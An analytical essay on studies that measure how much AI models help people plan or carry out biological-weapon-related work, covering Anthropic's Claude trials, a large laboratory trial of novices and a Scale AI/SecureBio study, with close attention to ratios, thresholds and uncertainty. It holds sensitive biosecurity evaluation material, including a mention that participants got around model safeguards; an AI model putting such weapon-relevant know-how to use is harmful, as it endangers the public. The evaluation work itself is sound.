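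An unqualified version of this claim also appeared that July in a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and the internet. Its chapter *Public Safety* stated that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks, compared with the internet. NTIA cited RAND's study nearby, but its note to this sentence gave only a possible counterexample. Earlier in the chapter, it had written that the comparison between open models and sources such as search engines "remains unclear".

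This was a serious overstatement because the report concerned models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Mouton and colleagues had tested only models with safeguards. In OpenAI's trial, the experts who used a model without safeguards made the largest gains.

The interim international report on AI safety, which the UK government published in May 2024, summarized the evidence briefly and accurately. It stated that the "limited studies available do not provide clear evidence" of uplift over the internet, and added that few studies had examined the question and that their results were mixed. An official who read this would know that the danger was unproven, but would have no reason to think that anyone had ruled it out. Walsh had similarly warned policymakers in March that neither study was definitive and that both had tested planning or access to information, not the making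 of a weapon.

### What later models changed

Both studies tested models from 2023, and both teams warned that later ones might be more dangerous. The official assessments changed within a year. According to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, the January 2025 edition of the international report described models whose technical instructions could "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD". That compares a model's own output with an expert's, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it shows how quickly the GPT-4 evidence was going out of date. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 later that year, people with the model wrote plans that scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's.

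RAND also published other researchers' very different conclusion. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The two publications covered different models and used different kinds of evidence, but someone who knew only the titles and press releases might think RAND had reversed itself.

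OpenAI's position changed too. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. OpenAI then gave its ChatGPT Agent a "High capability" rating in biology, according to *Risky Business* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit. By then the company was no longer waiting for conclusive evidence of harm. It wrote that it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

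## Anthropic's 2025 Claude Opus 4 trial: plans that scored 2.53 times higher

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had put on any earlier model, partly because of a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. This is a ratio of marks for written plans, and it was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, so it is less alarming than it looks beside OpenAI's result with GPT-4.

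### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which covers Opus 4 and the less capable Sonnet 4, describes the trial. Anthropic recruited people through two outside firms and formed groups of 8 to 10. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

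| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 | 0 |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 |

Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical failures. In a later trial, Anthropic used this term for errors that would each probably make a plan unworkable.

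Anthropic called the trial "controlled" but did not say whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether the graders knew who had used the model. Both matter in an experiment this small. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that was probably weaker than the released one.

The ratio depends on the rubric as well as the model. Deloitte had updated its rubric since an earlier trial of Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic gave that model's ratio under the new rubric as 1.53.

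### Marks and chances of success

A score of 63 percent is the share of marks a plan earned, not its chance of working. If success means a plan without critical failures, nobody in any group succeeded, so the difference in success rates is zero and the ratio, zero divided by zero, is undefined. Success may still have been possible, because a group of ten with no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent.

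Anyone who reports that Opus 4 "doubled the chance of success" assumes two things that the trial did not test: that some people would have succeeded without the model, and that the chance of success rises in proportion to a plan's score.

The second claim could understate or overstate the increase in danger. Suppose that a plan has five essential steps, and that the average score is also the chance of getting each step right. The chance of getting all five right would be 0.25^5, or 0.1 percent, for the control group and 0.63^5, or 9.9 percent, with Opus 4, which is about 100 times higher. But if everyone gets the same essential step wrong, the chance of success is zero for both groups. We can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, so we have no basis for calling 2.53 either a cautious or an exaggerated estimate.

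### Thresholds that no score could reach

Anthropic's analysis of possible threats indicated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would add significant risk. This trial could not have placed Opus 4 in that highest category, however dangerous the model was, because the control group scored 25 percent. Even if everyone with the model had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4 and the raw uplift 0.75.

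The table shows the average score that people with the model would need to reach each threshold.

| Control group's score | Ratio of 2.8 | Ratio of 5 | Gain of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% (actual result) | 70% | impossible | impossible |
| 40% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If the control group had scored more than about 36 percent, even perfect plans would have counted as an acceptable risk. If it had scored 10 percent, a model that raised the average to 30 percent would have failed the test, even though Opus 4 passed with 63 percent.

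Anthropic did not define "raw uplift". If the term meant the average score of people with the model, rather than their gain over the control group, 0.8 was reachable and Opus 4 fell 17 points short. The limit on the ratio would still apply.

The mismatch probably arose because Anthropic took the thresholds from an analysis of real attacks. Anthropic wrote that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real scenarios, but that it had adopted "a similar uplift threshold" to be conservative. A fivefold increase is easily possible when an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but not when the baseline is a mark of 25 percent, which can at most quadruple. The borrowed threshold also may not be conservative, because the chance of a workable plan could rise much more than the marks do.

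### How uncertain is 2.53?

The answer depends on what "± 13%" means, which Anthropic did not explain alongside the scores. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores or the standard error of the group's average. The standard error measures how far the average is likely to be off by chance, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size. The figure could also be half the width of a 95 percent confidence interval, or about two standard errors.

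An approximate 95 percent interval for the ratio is

2.53 × exp(±1.96 × √[(s₁ / m₁)² + (s₀ / m₀)²])

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores with and without the model, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard errors. If 13 is the standard deviation and each group had eight people, both standard errors are 13 / √8, or 4.6 points. The square root in the formula is then about 0.20, and the interval runs from 1.7 to 3.7. The table gives the results for all three readings, again with eight people in each group.

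| Meaning of "±" | Interval for Opus 4 (2.53) | Interval for Sonnet 4 (1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Half of a 95 percent interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The interval for Opus 4 includes the threshold of 2.8 under every interpretation, so the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below it. With ten people in each group, the first interval would shrink only slightly, to between 1.8 and 3.6.

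Standard error is the least plausible reading of the 13, because it would mean that individual scores had a standard deviation of 37 to 41 points. A group that averages 25 percent could have that much spread only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or close to 100, which is hard to believe when every plan had critical failures. On the other two readings, the trial is good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans. If 13 is the standard deviation, the gain of 38 points has an interval of about 25 to 51.

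These intervals cover only the luck of who took part. Another team of graders or a different rubric could move the ratio further.

### A precaution on the safe side of the line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. A "rule-out" test can show that a model is below this threshold of ability, and a harder "rule-in" test can show that a model has crossed it.

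Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the level. But the trial result was close enough to the threshold that the company could not rule this out, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as "a precautionary, provisional action". It released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

The other evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 at length found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, though the model still made critical errors. The model scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks it did alone. Anthropic considered scores above 0.80 worrying and those between 0.50 and 0.80 inconclusive. But Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 that would have caused concern and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7.

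Acting on a result below the threshold can make sense because a single estimate from fewer than 20 people is too uncertain for a strict pass or fail. A better rule would require the whole interval to be below 2.8. If "±" means the standard deviation, Sonnet 4 meets this requirement and Opus 4 does not, which matches Anthropic's decisions.

The precautions were also fairly inexpensive. The new protections included classifiers, programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of the classifiers at close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models.

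The ratio of 2.53 was in the range that Anthropic considered acceptable, and the company activated ASL-3 because several kinds of evidence left it unsure. Some retellings leave this reasoning out, such as *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that describes the ratio as "enough to trigger activation" of ASL-3.

### The expert trials

Opus 4.1 followed in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes it as a small improvement. The company tested the model without human participants and kept the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

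Later that year, Anthropic reported a different kind of trial for Opus 4.5, to test whether its models could help much more capable groups, such as state weapons programs. It asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and Deloitte designed a rubric with 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic decided in advance that it would be an important warning sign if people using the model scored more than 2 times as high as controls, or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures. People with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

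The 2.53 ratio for Opus 4 comes from novices planning an acquisition, while the 1.97 ratio for Opus 4.5 comes from experts writing a protocol, so the lower figure doesn't show that the newer model was less dangerous. In the expert trial, Opus 4 had a ratio of 1.82.

Even the expert trials are hard to compare with one another. The next table shows the results Anthropic reported in its cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The control scores come from dividing each average score by its ratio.

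| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Ratio | Control score | Critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | not stated | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 9.57 |
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5, first report | 4 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.5, second report | 4 | 0.61 | not stated | not stated | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | not stated | not stated | 6.6 |
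| Mythos Preview | 3 | not stated | not stated | not stated | 4.3 |

Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial, including controls, had four days, while those in the Opus 4 trial had two. The later controls did better, so the same score would have produced a lower ratio. The two ratios would imply an 8 percent improvement if the trials had shared a control group, but they did not. The average scores suggest a 34 percent improvement, but part of that may come from the extra days, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the newer model either.

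A small difference in scores can also separate a warning sign from a pass. The Opus 4.5 group scored 0.668 and controls scored 0.339, a ratio of 1.97. A score of 0.678, one percentage point higher, would have brought the ratio to 2.

### Critical failures replace the ratio

In early 2026, Anthropic repeated the virology trial for Opus 4.6. It gave the average score for Opus 4.5 as 0.61 instead of 0.668, without explaining the change. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would fall from 1.97 to 1.80. Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, although most other tests suggested that it was at least as capable in biology. The lower score could be because its group had three days instead of four, but it could also be due to chance or to who took part.

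Anthropic no longer listed a ratio among its thresholds for this trial. It also lowered the threshold for critical failures from an average of 4.5 to 1.8, which makes a warning much harder to trigger. The company argued that the new number better reflected the obstacles people face when trying to carry out a complex protocol.

That argument is reasonable, since a protocol with four critical failures would not work either. But in April 2026, Anthropic reported that biologists using a later model, Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3 critical failures. That result would have been an important warning sign under the original standard but was not under the new one.

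This trial compared 12 people who had Mythos Preview with 10 who had Opus 4.6 and 6 who had only the internet. Anthropic wrote that the Mythos Preview group produced significantly better protocols than the internet group, but gave no ratio in the text. It also reported that nobody produced a complete protocol and that the best one had two critical failures, which is a useful absolute result.

Anthropic also had the model write five protocols without a human participant, close to the AI-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the protocols written by biologists who used the model. With only five attempts the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the biologists added little to what the model could do alone.

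The Opus 4.6 card had also included a trial in which 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology wrote reports on new biological methods. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the controls. Anthropic had said in advance that it would look for a significant difference and for at least some participants who fully succeeded. No plan met the second condition, because the experts did not broadly judge any of them highly creative or likely to succeed. Requiring both is sensible, because higher scores alone cannot trigger a warning if every plan would still fail.

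### Teams, estimates and no trial at all

By June 2026, when Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it was describing uplift mostly in words. In one trial, five teams of three planned a biological catastrophe. The participants themselves reported "moderate-to-high uplift" for most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In another trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift", but with only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad performance there could change the result.

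Anthropic drew its strongest warning from an exercise about protecting crops from a disease. All six teams had an AI expert and access to Mythos 5. Three also had a plant disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage.

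The model might have reduced the specialists' advantage, but if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been.

The graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours in the exercise. Nobody did the work without AI, so a headline such as "36 times faster" (assuming eight-hour days) would compare a measured time with an estimate.

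By then, Anthropic had decided to treat Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background, though it still said this was hard to establish with full confidence. It no longer needed a trial with novices to justify the safeguards. The remaining question was whether a model could replace rare experts.

In July 2026, Anthropic ran no human trials for Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable in this area than Mythos 5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, soon urged the company to scale up evaluations with human participants.

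Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share a single underlying system. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. An official deciding whether these safeguards and access rules are adequate cannot extend the old series of ratios to the new models, because Anthropic has changed the participants, tasks and measures several times since the Opus 4 trial.

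### "Doubling or tripling the likelihood of success"

Anthropic was careful when it first retold the Opus 4 result. Its post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) stated that people with the model received "much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical failures. The post also called such trials imperfect proxies for the real world and described AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk.

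Four months later, Amodei went further in his essay, writing that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed that language models might already be giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He did not name a trial or give a baseline.

The Opus 4 trial is the most likely source. Anthropic published it in May 2025, its ratio of 2.53 lies between two and three, and Amodei wrote that the measurements led to the ASL-3 decision for Opus 4. The other published ratios, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 in the same trial and 1.82 for Opus 4 in the virology trial, fit less well. If 2.53 is the source, Amodei presented a ratio of scores as a ratio of probabilities, although no participant had written a plan without critical failures.

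Anthropic had also measured practical success in a 2024 laboratory pilot and found no evidence of uplift. But the pilot had only eight participants and used an older model. The tasks were basic, and even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, so the result is weak evidence about what Opus 4 could do.

Amodei may have had unpublished evidence in mind. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic wrote that it estimated success rates for the whole process with and without an AI model, and that it kept some sensitive results private. Those estimates could support a statement about the likelihood of success. But Anthropic also wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. If Amodei meant those estimates, calling them "measurements" would be misleading, because they are calculations that depend on assumptions.

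Amodei's sentence is more cautious than a short quotation suggests, because he used both "may" and "perhaps" and referred to several areas rather than a complete attack. He added that models were probably only approaching the point where they could guide someone with a general science degree through the whole process. His case for safeguards depends much more on how many people an attack could kill than on this ratio.

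An official who reads "tripling the likelihood of success" will probably imagine three successful attacks where there would have been one. An accurate version would be: "In a small trial, people with Opus 4 earned 63 percent of the marks for a written plan, compared with 25 percent for people with only the internet. Every plan contained critical failures."

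## Two studies from February 2026 with opposite headlines

In February 2026, two teams published studies of how much AI models help novices with biology. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed a sequence of laboratory tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions and computer-based problems. Both studies used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference in results.

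### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research nonprofit. The 153 participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence, because building a virus from its genetic code requires all three. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of the whole core sequence as its main outcome.

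All participants took a four-hour class on using language models before random assignment. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous biology questions, so the trial measured what the models could do for novices rather than what the public versions would allow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

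The table shows how many people in each group succeeded, with counts worked out from the published rates.

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
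| Cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

The main result depended on how many people finished cloning. Fourteen people produced the virus with models and 9 in the internet group did, but only 4 of the 14 also finished cloning, compared with 5 of the 9. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used them submitted their first request for materials sooner but did not request the right ones any sooner.

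The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, because the supplies it had provided made the original mark too hard to reach. It did not yet know which participants had used models, so it could not have designed the change to favor either group.

### Headlines the laboratory data allow

A journalist could accurately write that AI models had "no significant effect" on completing the core sequence. This is the most defensible headline because it reports the outcome the team chose in advance. But the trial was much less sensitive than planned. The team had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish, but only 6.6 percent of the internet group did. At that rate, the trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling, so a real doubling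 would probably have been reported as "no significant effect."

So few people finished that the direction of the result is also fragile. If one more person with model access and one fewer without it had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

A headline saying that models had no significant effect on "laboratory skills" would be less accurate. Success in cell culture was 13.6 percentage points higher with models, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent succeeded with models and 62.5 percent without, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

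These figures warrant caution. The team used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and makes significance easier to reach, and it did not correct for testing several tasks. Leaving out people who stopped attending can also undo the balance that random assignment creates. Still, the earlier finish and the higher success rate both suggest a benefit, so models probably did help somewhat with cell culture.

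A second possible headline is that AI made novices "1.4 times as likely to succeed". This figure comes from a Bayesian analysis that the team added because so few people had completed the tasks. The analysis combined all five tasks, allowed for differences in participants' skill, and predicted the effect on a similar task that nobody in the trial had done. The estimate was 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that models helped at all.

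That estimate is for a typical single task. For the core sequence, the same analysis gave 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though fewer people finished it with models than without. The estimate is above 1 because the analysis also uses results from other tasks, and the model group did better on four of the five. This is reasonable if models help about equally with each task, but the trouble with cloning suggests that they may not. "Perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task" would be a fair summary, but it is too long for most headlines.

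The intervals for the simple ratio of completion rates and for the typical task are also easy to mix up, because both happen to end at 2.62.

People with AI did better at 21 of 22 steps, which could make a more alarming headline, but the steps are not 22 separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who never starts a task fails every later step in it, so a group that is ahead early tends to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues handled this better by estimating, for each task, the probability that models helped people get further, which ranged from 81 to 96 percent. At the halfway marks the team had registered in advance, the model group was ahead on three of four tasks and level on virus production. Active Site's public summary gives the step count as 16 of 17, apparently because it included only the core tasks.

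Finally, the interval is wide enough that the completion rate could have doubled or fallen sharply. A cautious writer could truthfully say that "a doubling is not ruled out", but quoting only the upper end would make the trial sound like a warning, when it mostly shows that too few people finished.

### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

A claim of "no effect" needs evidence that any effect lies within bounds set in advance, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for claims of safety. Those bounds must be stated in some unit, and the conclusion from the laboratory trial depends on which unit is used.

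The result is quite informative about the difference in percentage points. The team had planned for a gain of 21.6 points, and the interval excludes any gain above 6.9. If an official had decided beforehand that only a gain of at least 10 points would matter, the trial would be good evidence that mid-2025 models did not produce one under these conditions. The result is much less informative about the ratio, because it does not rule out a doubling.

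I don't think either official is wrong, but the absolute result is reassuring partly because the tasks were so hard. With a year instead of eight weeks, more people in both groups would probably finish, and the same ratio would produce a larger absolute difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, a trial using the same one-sided test would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

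Active Site words the main result carefully. Its summary says models gave no "statistically significant advantage" on the core tasks, mentions the positive trend, and warns that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Active Site also reports "some confidence" that there was no large effect. This is reasonable for the difference in completion rates but less so for the ratio, because the summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for it.

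The summary also explains the low completion rate by multiplying the chances of finishing each of the three tasks, which is valid only if the tasks were independent. Multiplying the rates predicts one or two finishers in each group, but there were four in one and five in the other, so people who could do one task were evidently more likely to be able to do the next.

### Novices who outscored experts

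Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, studied 57 novices in two groups. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

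The written questions made up six of the eight sets of tasks, so much of the evidence comes from ten people. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which may have made them better at using these models than most novices.

The abstract states that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The paper labels the interval as an odds-ratio interval, and its adjusted accuracies, about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, confirm this. An accuracy of 5 percent means odds of 0.053, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or about 18 percent accuracy. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, or about 12 percentage points, and people with models still got more than four fifths of the answers wrong.

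Results for individual tests varied widely. The table gives average scores for four of them.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| A coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| A long virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

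Zhang and colleagues write that the gap was "even larger" on the pathogen test than on the virology test. This is true of the difference, but the ratio was larger on the virology test.

The scoring probably made the ratios larger. On the virology and pathogen tests, participants had to select every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has five statements and a participant judges each one independently. A participant who judges each statement correctly 55 percent of the time gets the whole question right 5 percent of the time. If a model raises that 55 percent to 70 percent, the participant gets 17 percent of questions right. Accuracy on whole questions more than triples, although accuracy on each statement rises by only about a quarter. Participants with models also did better when the researchers gave partial credit, so the improvement was real, but its size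 depends on how strict the scoring is.

Experts had taken four of the tests without models. Novices with models beat them on three, including virology troubleshooting (27.7 to 22.2 percent) and the pathogen test (41.3 to 31.0 percent). The experts did better on molecular biology (32.5 to 25.3 percent). But they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. The result shows that a novice with a model can outscore an expert who has less time and no model, but not how a novice would compare with an expert who had the same time or the same model.

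The abstract also states that 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" getting around the models' safeguards. The body of the paper supports a weaker claim. An AI model read participants' notes and found no sign of such difficulty in 89.6 percent of cases. Some of those participants may have met refusals and not written about them.

### Why both results can be true

The headlines differ mainly because Zhang and colleagues scored answers to questions, while Hong and colleagues counted completed laboratory work. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the same virology test that Zhang and colleagues used, but those models did not produce a clear gain in completed work.

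Part of the shortfall in the laboratory trial came from a lack of accurate, specific advice. Many people would attribute the shortfall to hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't teach, and there is some evidence for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show how to hold and move things. But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which relies heavily on hands-on technique. They made frequent mistakes in cloning, which involved more planning and sequence analysis and sounds like a better job for a language model.

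Participants also struggled to use the models well. On Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2 percent, while novices using models scored 25.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people relied on the models in the wrong way, for example by trusting them too little. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an unhealthy cell culture might have helped. The model group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

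Heavier use would not necessarily have solved the problem. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture, but the interval was wide, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

Time may also matter. A tool that finds and explains information quickly helps a lot when someone has 90 minutes to answer a question, but less when they have eight weeks to find much of the same information themselves. The long virology problem fits this idea. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper before they began, and models then made no significant difference. They suspect that providing the paper removed much of the models' advantage, although they also left a required part out of the instructions.

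An official could summarize both results by saying that mid-2025 models made novices much better at answering difficult biology questions, but that it was unclear whether this helped them finish laboratory work. Averaging the results or treating the second study as a correction of the first would be a mistake.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a smaller test of practical skill at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT with the o1 model. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

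The size of the effect depends on which success one counts.

| Measure of success | With ChatGPT | Internet only | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 | 40 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Final test detected the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 | 20 |

Three people in the ChatGPT group succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the internet group. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, chance would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26 percent of the time, yet a headline writer could truthfully say that ChatGPT "tripled" success. Experts gave hints to people who got stuck, so the internet group's success rate is probably higher than it would have been without them.

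The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small for statistical conclusions, and its observations may be more useful than its success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. An official could not tell from a success rate alone which of these problems a developer could easily fix.

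### Experts and newer models

A common objection to all of these studies is that novices are the wrong people to test. Trained scientists know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. If governments wait until novices succeed in a trial, experts could already have had dangerous help for some time. Past attackers have also included people with graduate degrees in science, such as some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s.

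The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose a country has 1,000 novices for every expert, and the same small share of each group wants to cause mass harm. Experts would then be the larger threat only if each was more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed. That is quite possible for a difficult weapon, since a novice's chance may be close to zero. A model that raised that chance could therefore matter a great deal, even if it raised an expert's chance by more percentage points.

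The objection applies most strongly to anyone who reads "no significant effect on novices" as "no significant risk". Only 6 percent of participants finished three separate exercises with a harmless virus, in a laboratory that supplied everything they needed. This result gives no basis for estimating how much the same models would help a virologist who is stuck on one step.

One of the trial's researchers accepts much of this in a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The researcher describes the trial as a direct test of a single threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, and calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now. Such studies are harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. To account for differences between experts, each could do two comparable tasks in random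 order, one with a model and one without.

Both February studies are also out of date as guides to current models. According to the METR post, developers released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. The post proposes repeating such trials about every six months, and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million. Anthropic's 2026 trials with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 tested much newer models, but participants wrote protocols and plans, so officials can't use these trials to update the laboratory result directly.

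The laboratory trial does provide a baseline for later trials. Before it, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do this work without AI, and the low completion rates surprised most forecasters. If a later team uses the same tasks and finds that 20 percent of people with a new model complete the core sequence, the baseline will make it much easier to tell whether that is a large change. The team would still need a new internet group, because participants and search tools change too.

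### Wording an uncertain result

Readers can't tell from "no significant effect" or "1.4 times" how sure to be. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested ways of communicating uncertainty in two randomized trials, one in the United States and one in Norway (*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*). They analyzed answers from 995 adults who had read about a real study that found a small, uncertain benefit from wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19.

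Holst and colleagues varied two parts of the summary. They stated the overall certainty of the evidence in plain language, in the standard terms of a medical rating system called GRADE, or not at all. They also showed the margin of error to some people but not to others.

Plain language helped modestly. Among Americans who did not see a margin of error, 37 percent of those who read the plain-language statement correctly judged how certain the benefit was, compared with 21 percent of those who read no statement. In Norway, the figures were 53 and 42 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for the GRADE terms were inconclusive.

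The margin of error was harder to understand. About 27 percent of people who saw it correctly concluded that glasses might reduce the risk a little but might also increase it a little. Only about 2 percent of those who did not see it chose this answer. They had no way to know, so the correct response for them was "Don't know", but fewer than 5 percent gave it, which suggests that most people guess when the margin is missing.

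Adding a margin of error to the plain statement reduced the share of people who correctly judged the overall certainty, from 37 to 28 percent in the United States and from 53 to 37 percent in Norway. More people thought the evidence was very uncertain, when the intended answer was somewhat uncertain. Holst and colleagues suggest that readers counted the margin as an additional reason for doubt.

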